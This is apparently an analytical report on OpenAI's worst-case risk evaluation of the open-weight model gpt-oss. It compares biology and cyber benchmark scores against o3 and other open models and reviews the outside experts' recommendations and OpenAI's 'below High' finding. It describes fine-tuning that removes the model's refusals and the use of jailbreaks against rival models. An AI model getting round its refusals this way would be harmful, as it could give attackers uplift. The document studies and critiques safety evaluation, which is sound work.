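Using o3 as the baseline overstates what attackers already have, because nobody outside OpenAI can use the version of o3 that doesn't refuse. A real attacker has to get past the refusals repeatedly without losing the account. gpt-oss could therefore be more useful to an attacker even if it scored a little below o3.

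Among open models, the study compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, the May 2025 version of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It later added two more Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. These three represented the best models already available to download, and all of them answered without a browser.

To see how much a browser might help an open model, Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial tool that searches the web and writes reports. They inferred that it ran on R1 from a news article and posts by Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. Those sources date from January and February 2025, months before R1-0528 came out, so the tool may have used an older R1. Perplexity may also have fine-tuned the model. For both reasons, the tool's scores are only a rough guide to what R1-0528 could do with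 a browser.

### Scores on OpenAI's four tests

All the figures below are percentages, and the last column is the plain average of the four tests.

| Model | Browser | Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, anti-refusal version | No | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 | 43.9 |
| gpt-oss, biology version | Yes | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 | 50.3 |
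| o3, refusals removed | Yes | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | No | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 | 46.3 |
| Kimi K2 | No | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | No | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 | 45.9 |

The biology version's score has a margin of error of about ±8.5 points on ProtocolQA and about ±12 on TroubleshootingBench. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but a gap of two or three points on either test is little evidence that one model is better.

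Nearly all of the gap between the biology version of gpt-oss and o3 comes from two fault-finding tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. o3 led by 11 points on ProtocolQA, or about 12 of 108 questions, which is probably a real difference. It led by 6.5 points on TroubleshootingBench, or three to four of 52 questions. On Gryphon Free Response, the two models were half a point apart.

Wallace and colleagues write that the biology version scored one point higher than o3 on Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, but their own chart shows it scoring 1.2 points lower. The chart is more likely to be right, since o3 also scored higher than the release version in OpenAI's published results. Either way, a gap of about one point amounts to a tie. gpt-oss had roughly caught up with o3 on questions about knowledge but was still worse at working out why an experiment had failed.

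Against the open models, the biology version had its clearest lead on TroubleshootingBench, where it beat R1 by 7.3 points, or about four of the 52 questions, and the other two by slightly more. Wallace and colleagues call the advantage statistically significant, both for this version and for the original gpt-oss. Repeated runs can show that gpt-oss does better on these questions, but a different set of protocols might have favoured another model. Still, the protocols were unpublished, so gpt-oss can't have beaten R1 simply by memorising more of them.

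On ProtocolQA, the biology version scored 4.4 points higher than R1, a difference of about five questions, and nearly 13 points higher than Kimi K2. On Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, it was about level with Kimi K2 and level with Perplexity Deep Research, which scored 75.5%.

On Gryphon Free Response, R1 scored 2.9 points higher than the biology version of gpt-oss and Qwen3 scored 5.3 points higher, though Wallace and colleagues say that all three open rivals were within noise of it. The rivals were at a disadvantage because they refused some of the questions. The team used jailbreaks, which can make answers worse, and discarded any answers that were still refusals. Developers of a dangerous application would instead train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

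### Two rivals that arrived midway

When OpenAI began these comparisons, R1-0528 was the strongest open model. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during the study, and concluded that these two models were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

The scores support this on two of the four tests. On Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, the biology version led R1 by 7.0 points but Kimi K2 by only 1.1. On Gryphon Free Response, it trailed R1 and trailed Qwen3 by more. On the two fault-finding tests, R1 remained the strongest open rival, so the new models did not reduce gpt-oss's lead.

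Even the change on Biorisk Tacit Knowledge is smaller than it looks. If Perplexity Deep Research was R1 with a browser, an older open model had already matched the biology version of gpt-oss when it could search the web. Kimi K2 scored almost as high without searching, which is more impressive, but an attacker who can connect a model to a browser would care mainly about the final score.

The finding about gpt-oss's marginal risk also depends heavily on its date. The same model would have looked like a larger advance in June 2025 than it did in August, because other open models came out in between.

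### SecureBio's results

SecureBio's four tests give a different picture of gpt-oss and o3. Wallace and colleagues report these scores, again in percentages:

| Model | VCT, text only | HPCT | MBCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, anti-refusal version | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| gpt-oss with browsing training added | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| gpt-oss, biology version | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
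| DeepSeek R1-0528, no browser | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browser | – | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

On the three SecureBio tests that o3 took, o3 averaged 50.4% and the biology version of gpt-oss averaged 50.1%. gpt-oss did better on practical work with pathogens and slightly better on molecular biology methods, while o3 did better on rare specialist knowledge. Wallace and colleagues therefore describe the two as similar on SecureBio's tests. Their abstract says only that the retrained gpt-oss underperforms o3, which is true of the average on OpenAI's own tests but not of SecureBio's.

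A virology score for o3, which the comparison lacks, might have changed the result. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the full VCT, which includes images. If o3 had scored the same on the text-only questions, its average lead over the biology version would have been about 2 points instead of 0.3.

The comparison with R1 needs more care. Wallace and colleagues write that the worst-case versions of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with browsing. For the biology version, the published scores give that result only if the virology test is left out:

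| Version of gpt-oss | Lead over Perplexity Deep Research, all four tests | Lead without VCT |
|---|---|---|
| With browsing training added | 1.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Biology version | 1.0 point | 4.1 points |

The average probably leaves out VCT because o3 has no score on it, so only the other three tests can be averaged for all the models. That would be sensible for a comparison with o3, but R1's average could include VCT. VCT is also the test where gpt-oss's score fell during training, so leaving it out removes the result that most reduces gpt-oss's lead.

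One argument for the higher figure is that an attacker could use different versions for different tasks, returning to the anti-refusal version for virology. Taking the best gpt-oss score on each test gives a lead of 3.0 points, at the bottom of the stated range. But choosing the best of three scores favors those that were high by chance, so the true lead is probably a little smaller.

Besides running these four tests, SecureBio gave the model long biological design tasks, had people probe it by hand for dangerous behaviour, and tested it as an agent on challenges that OpenAI describes only as fragment and screening tasks. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than an ordinary R1-0528 but remained below o3 in reliability and depth. This supports the ranking from OpenAI's own tests, but it is hard to say how strongly because OpenAI gave no scores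 for the additional work. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out, so only OpenAI's tests support the claim that those two were competitive with the biology version.

### Unequal treatment of the open models

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible by retraining it, and gave it a browser, but tested R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 roughly as their developers had published them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the other models' worst-case capabilities, and say they lacked the capacity to retrain every model.

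On OpenAI's four tests, the biology version of gpt-oss averaged 4.0 points more than R1. gpt-oss averaged 43.9% after OpenAI removed its refusals, and the browser and biology training together then added 6.4 points. If the same training had also added 6.4 points to R1, R1 would have finished 2.4 points ahead. If it had added nothing to R1, gpt-oss would still have led by 4.0 points. OpenAI's comparison can't distinguish between these cases, so it can't establish whether gpt-oss advances what attackers can do.

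A browser, at least, would probably have helped the other open models. On SecureBio's tests, Perplexity Deep Research averaged 7.1 points more than R1 without a browser, while browsing training raised gpt-oss's average by 2.4 points. On Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, Perplexity's tool scored 6.8 points higher than R1. If Kimi K2 had gained half as much on that test, it would have reached 78%, above both o3 and the biology version of gpt-oss.

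This bias makes OpenAI's conclusion safer because it works against it. As long as extra training and tools don't make a rival worse, the measured lead is the most that gpt-oss could have added under OpenAI's procedure. Wallace and colleagues say that most differences in set-up favoured their own model, so a rival that still beat it is likely to be more capable. This reasoning doesn't extend to attackers who use other methods. For example, gpt-oss has weak factual recall for a model of its ability, so training it on a large body of biology documents might help it more than it would help a bigger model that can already recall the material.

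The scores allow one comparison on nearly equal terms, between the three rivals and the anti-refusal version of gpt-oss, which had neither a browser nor biology training. On OpenAI's tests, this version came last of the four on both knowledge tests, second on ProtocolQA and first on TroubleshootingBench. Its average was almost the same as Kimi K2's and about two points below those of R1 and Qwen3, so people could already download better models for answering questions about biological threats.

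The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where the anti-refusal version of gpt-oss beat R1 by 5.3 points, so its lead there did not come from special treatment. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss also beat R1 on equal terms, by 6.6 points on average, mostly because of a 15-point lead on WCB. These results are the best evidence that gpt-oss added something new. OpenAI could have measured how much by retraining one rival model, most obviously R1, although adapting its training software to another company's much larger model would have taken time.

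For biology, the comparisons make it likely that the net new harm was limited, as Wallace and colleagues later put it. The comparisons give a rough upper limit on that harm but don't measure it.

### Size and running cost

Models with the same score can be very different to use. Wallace and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out factors such as how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it makes things up.

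gpt-oss is much smaller than its rivals, which makes it easier to run. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Qwen3 has 235 billion, with 22 billion active, and Kimi K2 has about a trillion in total. gpt-oss has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so it uses roughly a seventh of R1's computation per token. It also fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights alone would fill nine of these processors, and Kimi K2's would fill thirteen.

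Independent testing at the time of the release supported the same conclusion. Willison (2025) quotes the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which ranked gpt-oss behind R1-0528 and Qwen3 in general ability but called it the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100. By that account, gpt-oss made existing abilities available on less hardware rather than extending them.

A group with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed could easily rent nine processors. The saving matters more to someone working alone, whose alternative to owning the hardware is to use a larger model through a hosting company, which may keep records and respond to complaints. It also makes repeated attempts and further fine-tuning cheaper. Someone could redo a failed training run on gpt-oss several times for the price of one run on R1.

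However, gpt-oss often invented answers when it had no browser. It answered 78% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA wrongly, compared with 75% for o4-mini. OpenAI did not publish this figure for the other open models, so it is unclear whether gpt-oss did worse than they did.

### The ratchet

Within days of the release, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that judging a model by what it adds to existing ones can justify a long series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the one before. He approved of having both an absolute limit and a relative one, as long as OpenAI would have held the model back for exceeding either. But he pointed out that the relative limit rises whenever a less careful developer publishes something stronger. It can also rise when a company releases a model that is somewhat better than the rest, but not by enough to count as a significant advance,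 because the next company can then compare its own model with that one.

Small advances could add up quickly on TroubleshootingBench. The best open model before gpt-oss scored 18.4%, and the biology version of gpt-oss scored 25.7%. Two more rises of the same size would take open models past the strong-expert score of 36.4%. OpenAI described gpt-oss's lead on this test as statistically significant but concluded that the release did not significantly advance the frontier. Both can be true, because a statistically significant difference can still be small. But OpenAI published no figure for how large an advance would have been too large, so the next developer could easily describe its own advance as small too.

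Wallace and colleagues give much the same warning. They write that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements", and that developers should therefore also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold accounts for absolute risk in the company's own releases because its baseline is fixed, but it doesn't constrain companies that have no such threshold.

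The usual reply is that releasing a model no more dangerous than those already available adds little risk. Someone who can already download Kimi K2 gains little new ability from gpt-oss. Mowshowitz largely accepted this argument. He also thought that if other companies were going to publish their models whatever OpenAI did, one more release would not prompt a series of others.

That reply works well for knowledge questions, where open rivals had already equalled or passed gpt-oss. It is weaker for fault-finding and for cost, where gpt-oss went beyond what was available. It also assumes that releases don't influence each other. Mowshowitz expected gpt-oss to influence later models and saw this as the release's main downside. He thought Chinese companies would train their own models on its reasoning, which it writes out in full, and would work out parts of OpenAI's method from it. If he was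 right, part of the danger gpt-oss added came through later models, and no test of gpt-oss itself could measure that part.

### Where gpt-oss stands in 2026

Other open models have since scored higher than gpt-oss on biology tests. In November 2026, Reflection reported HPCT scores for several current open models. Those scores appear here beside the 2025 scores.

| Model | Year of test | HPCT score (%) |
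|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2026 | 61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max | 2026 | 60 each |
| gpt-oss, biology version | 2025 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 2025 | 44.1 |
| Human experts | – | 31 |

The newer models, which anyone can download, score six or seven points higher than the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI retrained for biology. The gap is approximate because different organisations ran the tests in each year, and their prompts and tools may have differed. Still, the newer models' higher scores mean that any danger gpt-oss added to that of other open models in August 2025 is smaller today.

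The ratchet objection would predict these same figures. The best open score on HPCT rose by about 17 points between R1-0528 and Beam, and five developers' models are now within a point of each other. Each developer could truthfully tell its critics that an equally good model was already available. The scores can't show whether gpt-oss sped up the rise, since several of these companies were improving their models quickly before it came out.

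Closed models have since improved further. o3 scored 54.8% on WCB, the test of rare specialist knowledge, and the biology version of gpt-oss scored 47.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on the same test, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. On the full VCT, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, up from o3's 43.8% a year earlier. SecureBio publishes its results for nine companies' models on a public dashboard and reports that the leading models are still improving.

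gpt-oss keeps some of its advantage in size. Beam has 501 billion parameters, with 23 billion active for any one token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, with an estimated 50 billion active, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. Someone with a single processor can run gpt-oss but neither of those, so for that person the newer models' higher scores may not make much difference.

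## What the outside reviewers asked for and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI itself chose the study's training methods, main tests and rival models. Before running the procedure on gpt-oss, it asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to look for weaknesses. Kang is a computer scientist who co-wrote CVE-Bench, a test that uses real software vulnerabilities. In response to the reviewers' advice, OpenAI described refusals more clearly and improved its tests of whether a model can find faults in laboratory procedures. However, the reviewers were advising on a method, and the results OpenAI gave them came from o4-mini rather than gpt-oss.

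### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper, with unpublished details of the training data, the tasks and the scaffolds. It also sent test scores and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. Transcripts can show whether a model scored low because it lacked the knowledge, refused, or mishandled a tool. The reviewers could then question the researchers in a one-hour session.

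METR calls the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". OpenAI wanted recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and would either bring out more dangerous capability or add tests. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain.

The limit of fourteen business days, just under three weeks, favoured small improvements. It ruled out a laboratory trial like the one in Cambridge, which had eight weeks of sessions, and probably also extensive pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR doesn't list any ideas it held back, so it is hard to tell how much the limit narrowed its recommendations.

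An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also invited advice on ways to make the model safer. METR made one low-priority suggestion of this kind, which OpenAI did not adopt. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### Counting the recommendations

In the model card, OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers labelled high urgency. By those figures, it acted on 2 of the other 10. METR made 17 recommendations and labelled 6 high urgency.

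According to METR, OpenAI says it implemented 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table shows 8: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, and one of three requests for other information. The ninth is probably METR's request for clear criteria for High capability, which METR considers only partially addressed and doesn't count as implemented.

The urgency labels are harder to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only 5, yet they must account for 6 of the 12 high-urgency ones if METR labelled the other 6. Another reviewer may have asked for something that METR had also requested but considered less urgent, and OpenAI may have counted the two requests as one. The breakdown below is a reconstruction that matches all the published totals.

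| Recommendations | Made | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| METR's high-urgency requests | 6 | 6 (one partially) |
| A lower-priority METR request that another reviewer labelled high urgency | 1 | 1 |
| METR's remaining requests | 10 | 2 |
| High-urgency requests from SecureBio or Kang alone | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 11 |

Other patterns of overlap would also fit. In any case, METR considers all six of its requests at least partially addressed, so they did not include the three high-urgency requests that OpenAI declined. OpenAI does not say in the card who made the three declined requests.

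### From request to result

These totals count a rewritten sentence the same as a new benchmark. The most important changes involved ProtocolQA, the test on faults in published laboratory procedures. METR made several recommendations about it because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's other three biology tests. A low ProtocolQA score was therefore the main evidence that a model still fell short of experts.

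METR asked for more checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also reran o3 with certain websites blocked to make the comparison consistent.

The correction lowered scores on the only test where models were still below expert level, which favored OpenAI because it hoped to release a model. A test that gives undeserved credit should be fixed whoever benefits, but neither METR nor OpenAI says what was wrong or how far the scores fell. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the correction widened the gap between gpt-oss and the experts.

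METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, so OpenAI trained the model on protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. The biology data as a whole barely raised the ProtocolQA score, but the change made the study more convincing, because critics can no longer object that OpenAI never trained the model for its weakest test.

OpenAI also presents TroubleshootingBench, the test built on unpublished protocols, as part of its response to the reviewers on ProtocolQA. OpenAI may have started this work before the reviewers asked, because collecting the protocols, checking them and testing experts on them would be hard to finish in a few weeks.

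The new test supported the view that gpt-oss still fell short of experts, but it also provided much of the study's evidence that the release added something new.

METR asked for refusal rates before and after the malicious fine-tuning, with failures caused by refusing separated from failures of ability. Wallace and colleagues mostly responded with test scores for the anti-refusal version and gave few refusal rates. The scores are enough for the main purpose, since they show that most of the rise on Gryphon Free Response came from removing refusals.

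OpenAI responded less fully to METR's request for scaling plots, which would show how performance in biology and cybersecurity changes when the model uses more computation to answer. METR notes that OpenAI provided them for one evaluation, which is slightly unfair because the paper also has two such graphs for hacking puzzles. In biology, the paper has a graph for only one of the four main tests. METR still counts the request as implemented.

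METR was similarly generous about its question on attackers with few resources. It counted the question as answered by a threat model that describes only a well-funded attacker.

The review also led to some smaller changes. The researchers checked their training settings with colleagues to get the best performance, and they tried having gpt-oss choose among several possible commands in the hacking tests. They also updated the virology test, though the card's chart still uses the older version.

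### The three requests OpenAI declined

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to run all the evaluations with best-of-N scaffolding, in which a judge picks the best of several answers. OpenAI replied that it had already done some scaffolding experiments and expected full reruns to add little.

The experiments OpenAI had done were not close substitutes. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss chose between its own candidate next commands, and in biology, OpenAI took a majority vote on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model correctly explains a failed experiment in one attempt out of four, and gives the same wrong explanation in most of the others. A vote will usually pick the wrong explanation. But eight attempts have a 90% chance of including at least one correct explanation (1 − 0.75⁸), and a good judge could find it. The benefit depends on the judge, since one choosing at random would be right only 25% of the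 time. OpenAI didn't test a judge in biology.

The work involved is not much of a reason to skip best-of-N either. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench have 160 questions between them, so eight attempts per question would mean 1,280 answers per model, plus the judging. OpenAI had good reason to doubt that best-of-N would close the 25.8-point gap on ProtocolQA, but the 10.7-point gap on TroubleshootingBench was small enough to be worth checking.

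Another request was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds for High, because it imperfectly covers the real risks of troubleshooting. OpenAI refused, saying that the test provided a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. It added that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

Keeping ProtocolQA was sensible, since finding faults is a different skill from recalling facts and matters to anyone whose experiment fails. The claim that ProtocolQA was unique is less convincing, because OpenAI itself describes TroubleshootingBench as similar but uncontaminated. TroubleshootingBench would still have measured fault-finding if ProtocolQA had been dropped. The better argument for keeping both is that 52 questions are too few to support such an important judgement alone.

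Dropping ProtocolQA would have made the case for release look weaker without reversing the pattern of scores. TroubleshootingBench would have been the only remaining main biology test on which the biology version of gpt-oss scored below a strong individual expert.

The remaining request concerned attackers who could combine models by asking a closed model every question first and turning to an open model only when the closed one refuses. The reviewer suggested scoring the closed model's refusals as zero, then calculating how much the score rose when answers from a model that doesn't refuse replaced them. For example, if the closed model refused 20 of 100 questions and the open model answered half of those correctly, the score would rise by 10 points.

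OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its tests. With no refusals to replace, the combined score would equal the closed model's score and provide no information about real malicious tasks. OpenAI is right, but this is also a weakness in the tests, because an open model may help an attacker most with requests that closed models refuse, and harmless questions can't measure that help.

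OpenAI acknowledges that the exception was Gryphon Free Response, where it could have done the calculation. If a closed model refused every question on that test, adding the biology version of gpt-oss would have raised the score from zero to 71.5%. Adding Qwen3 Thinking, which was already available to download, would have raised it to 76.8%. The comparison would therefore have shown a danger from open models in general, but not that gpt-oss made it worse.

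### A review of methods

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, distinguishes several ways for outsiders to check a developer's work. In a replication, they rerun the tests to see whether the results match. In a methodology review, they examine whether the tests measure what they should and whether the procedure can support the developer's claims. In a holistic review, they follow the reasoning from the results to the release decision.

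METR classifies its work as a methodology review. The Forum considers such reviews most valuable early, when developers can still change their plans. The gpt-oss review came early enough to affect the training. But a methodology review can't catch mistakes that appear only when the tests run, such as a grader that rejects correct answers or a tool that stops too soon.

Three months after the release, OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) why it had asked outside reviewers to check its methods rather than run their own evaluation. It said that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for large-scale malicious fine-tuning, so an independent evaluation would probably have revealed little about the worst case. It thought checking the methods was a better use of reviewers' time.

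This is a good reason not to ask METR to repeat the training, but a weaker one not to have outsiders repeat the tests, because OpenAI could have let them use the versions it had already trained. SecureBio did run its own biology tests on a fine-tuned gpt-oss, which gave that part of the study some independent measurement. OpenAI could have arranged outside testing on ProtocolQA or the hacking puzzles too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates OpenAI's framework at 25% on third-party replication because the company makes no explicit commitment to have outsiders replicate its evaluations.

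OpenAI describes the review somewhat more favorably than METR does. In the model card, OpenAI says it engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its method, and it later wrote that they had highlighted gaps "which were addressed". METR says that one of its six most urgent requests was only partially addressed, and it does not endorse the finding that gpt-oss fell below High.

Steven Adler, who had criticised OpenAI for dropping its promise to test fine-tuned models, wrote that it had done a lot right this time. He praised it for doing some fine-tuning, getting useful outside feedback and publishing which recommendations it had adopted, though he didn't always understand its reasons. David Manheim, who is not in favour of open releases of frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted as responsibly as possible, but called that a very low bar.

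Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also welcomed the review. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, he called the choice of experts reasonable and saw no sign that OpenAI had picked them to get a favourable answer. He guessed that they were mostly happy with the tests' quality after OpenAI's changes. But he could not tell what they thought of OpenAI's overall interpretation, and he suggested asking experts about that in future. He himself didn't accept that the tests ruled out High capability.

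That would have been a useful addition, because a reviewer can approve of every test and still disagree about what the scores mean, especially when the developer has not published which scores would count as High.

### Who controlled the published account

METR published its statement on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this process did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit.

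METR originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because the company treats the content of unreleased drafts as confidential. The passage was part of METR's discussion of its request about the criteria for High capability, the one where OpenAI's response satisfied it least. Readers can't tell whether the differences were trivial or whether OpenAI changed how it described its criteria before publication.

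The edit is a loss, but OpenAI does not appear to have removed the criticism from the rest of the statement. METR reports that OpenAI would not share its thresholds, says it still has concerns about them, and gives a lower count of adopted recommendations than the one it attributes to OpenAI.

OpenAI says it reviews outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its sample contract terms go further than protecting confidential information requires, because assessors must submit any publication for written approval and the agreement's terms are themselves confidential. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment or free use of its models, regardless of the results, and some decline. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for evaluating companies' models, though it does accept access and usage credits. OpenAI's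 account of the gpt-oss review doesn't mention whether SecureBio or Kang accepted payment.

OpenAI had similarly reviewed METR's GPT-5 report that August. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. The same reasoning applies to the gpt-oss statement, as long as nobody presents it as an audit.

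*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would require that auditors have deep access to non-public information and be free to define their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Several METR staff and Adler are among the co-authors. The gpt-oss review partly met the access requirement, since the reviewers saw unpublished data and transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope, ran most of the tests and decided which advice to take.

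SecureBio has since published stricter rules for its own assessments. It keeps control of its analysis and public reports, and discloses whether it received funding. Developers may identify confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also tells readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. The passage OpenAI had removed from METR's statement might have qualified as confidential under these rules, but the reviewer would have made the final decision.

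OpenAI's arrangement with METR had not changed much by the following summer. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) again noted that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

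## How the scores became a finding of "below High"

The outside reviewers helped OpenAI improve its tests, but OpenAI alone decided what the scores meant, and it published little about that decision. Measuring gpt-oss, judging whether it had reached High and deciding to release it were separate steps, with different people responsible for each.

| Step | Who was responsible | What OpenAI has published about it |
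|---|---|---|
| Measuring what the retrained versions could do | Wallace and colleagues | Scores, an outline of the training and a list of limitations |
| Judging whether those versions had reached High | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | The conclusion and a few sentences of explanation |
| Deciding to release the weights | OpenAI's leadership | A statement that the results "contributed" to the decision |

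Wallace and colleagues left the final judgement of the risk to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. The SAG reviewed their results and found that even the retrained versions of gpt-oss were below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews a model's test results and can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. OpenAI says the group may find that a model has not crossed the threshold if its automated test results did not cross their indicative thresholds. The policy has no rule for a model that does well on some tests and badly on others, as gpt-oss did.

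### The argument through o3

OpenAI has not published the SAG's reasoning, but the paper's abstract implies a short argument for the finding:

1. The retrained gpt-oss scores below o3.
2. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.
3. Therefore the retrained gpt-oss is below High.

The comparison with o3 shows that gpt-oss is below High only if o3 is at least as capable in every skill that could take a model to High. gpt-oss was weaker on average on OpenAI's own biology tests, but it was level with o3 on the SecureBio tests that both took, and 4.6 points ahead on practical work with pathogens. "No better than o3 overall" would therefore be a more accurate premise than "below o3". The difference would hardly matter if o3 were far below High. But if o3 were close to the threshold, a model that was weaker on average might still reach High by being stronger in one important skill.

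In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that the SAG had found both models below High in every category. But it also wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross the High threshold soon. The tests suggested that o3 could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI considered that risk limited because such experts already know a great deal.

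The July 2025 post *ChatGPT Agent*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objects that OpenAI never explained why it thought o3 gave novices no meaningful help. It points out that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The objection is fair, although a high score on virology questions doesn't prove that a model can guide a beginner. The argument about gpt-oss depends on the finding about o3, and OpenAI published little to connect o3's test scores to that finding.

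A mistake about o3 would also have been easier to correct, because OpenAI could tighten the safeguards on its servers and had already added some that its policy did not require. The release of gpt-oss is permanent, so a borderline judgement about it needs more support.

OpenAI judged o3 partly on a version with its refusals removed and a browser attached, but it doesn't report having trained o3 further on biology. gpt-oss had that extra training and still did no better than o3 overall, which strengthens the argument that gpt-oss is below High.

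The argument is more convincing in cybersecurity, where o3 was further from High. In April, o3 could not complete OpenAI's practice-network scenarios unless it received part of the solution code. In tests by Pattern Labs, an outside security company, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. According to OpenAI's summary, Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The cyber version of gpt-oss scored slightly below o3 on professional hacking puzzles, so it would have needed a large improvement to reach High.

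In the model card, OpenAI gives two further reasons for the biology finding that don't depend on o3. gpt-oss missed the indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging, and it handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on seeing things. The text-only limit is a fairly weak reason, because a person can describe a result in words or ask another model to describe a photograph. A novice might leave out the important detail. That would make the model less convenient to use, but it could still help.

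### Why so much depended on ProtocolQA

METR pointed out that ProtocolQA was the only one of the four biology tests then in use on which o3 had not beaten the expert baselines. METR therefore thought this test might largely determine whether OpenAI classified a model as High.

In April, the version of o3 without refusals scored 43% on ProtocolQA when it could browse. That was one point above the median expert and 11 points below OpenAI's higher baseline of 54%. OpenAI later did more to keep leaked answers out of the test, and o3 scored 39.2% in the comparison with gpt-oss. The lower score doesn't undermine the finding that o3 was below High, since the SAG reached it when the score was higher.

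OpenAI's models also fell short on a second test, TroubleshootingBench, but by a smaller margin.

| Test | Questions | Correct answers at the strong-expert score | o3 | gpt-oss, biology version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 58 | 42 | 30 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 | 19 | 17 | 13 |

On TroubleshootingBench, o3 was about two answers short of a strong expert, and gpt-oss was about six short. On ProtocolQA, the shortfalls were 16 and 28 answers. Without ProtocolQA, the claim that o3 was below High would have depended on a very small gap, which would also have weakened the argument that gpt-oss was below High because it scored lower than o3.

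When one reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds, OpenAI refused and called the test a "required component" of the assessment. That could mean that a model must do well on ProtocolQA to count as High, or only that OpenAI must run the test. OpenAI's treatment of another model that summer seems inconsistent with the first meaning.

### The ChatGPT Agent precedent

ChatGPT Agent is a closed model that can browse websites, use a computer terminal and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025, 19 days before gpt-oss, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it chose the High label as a precaution.

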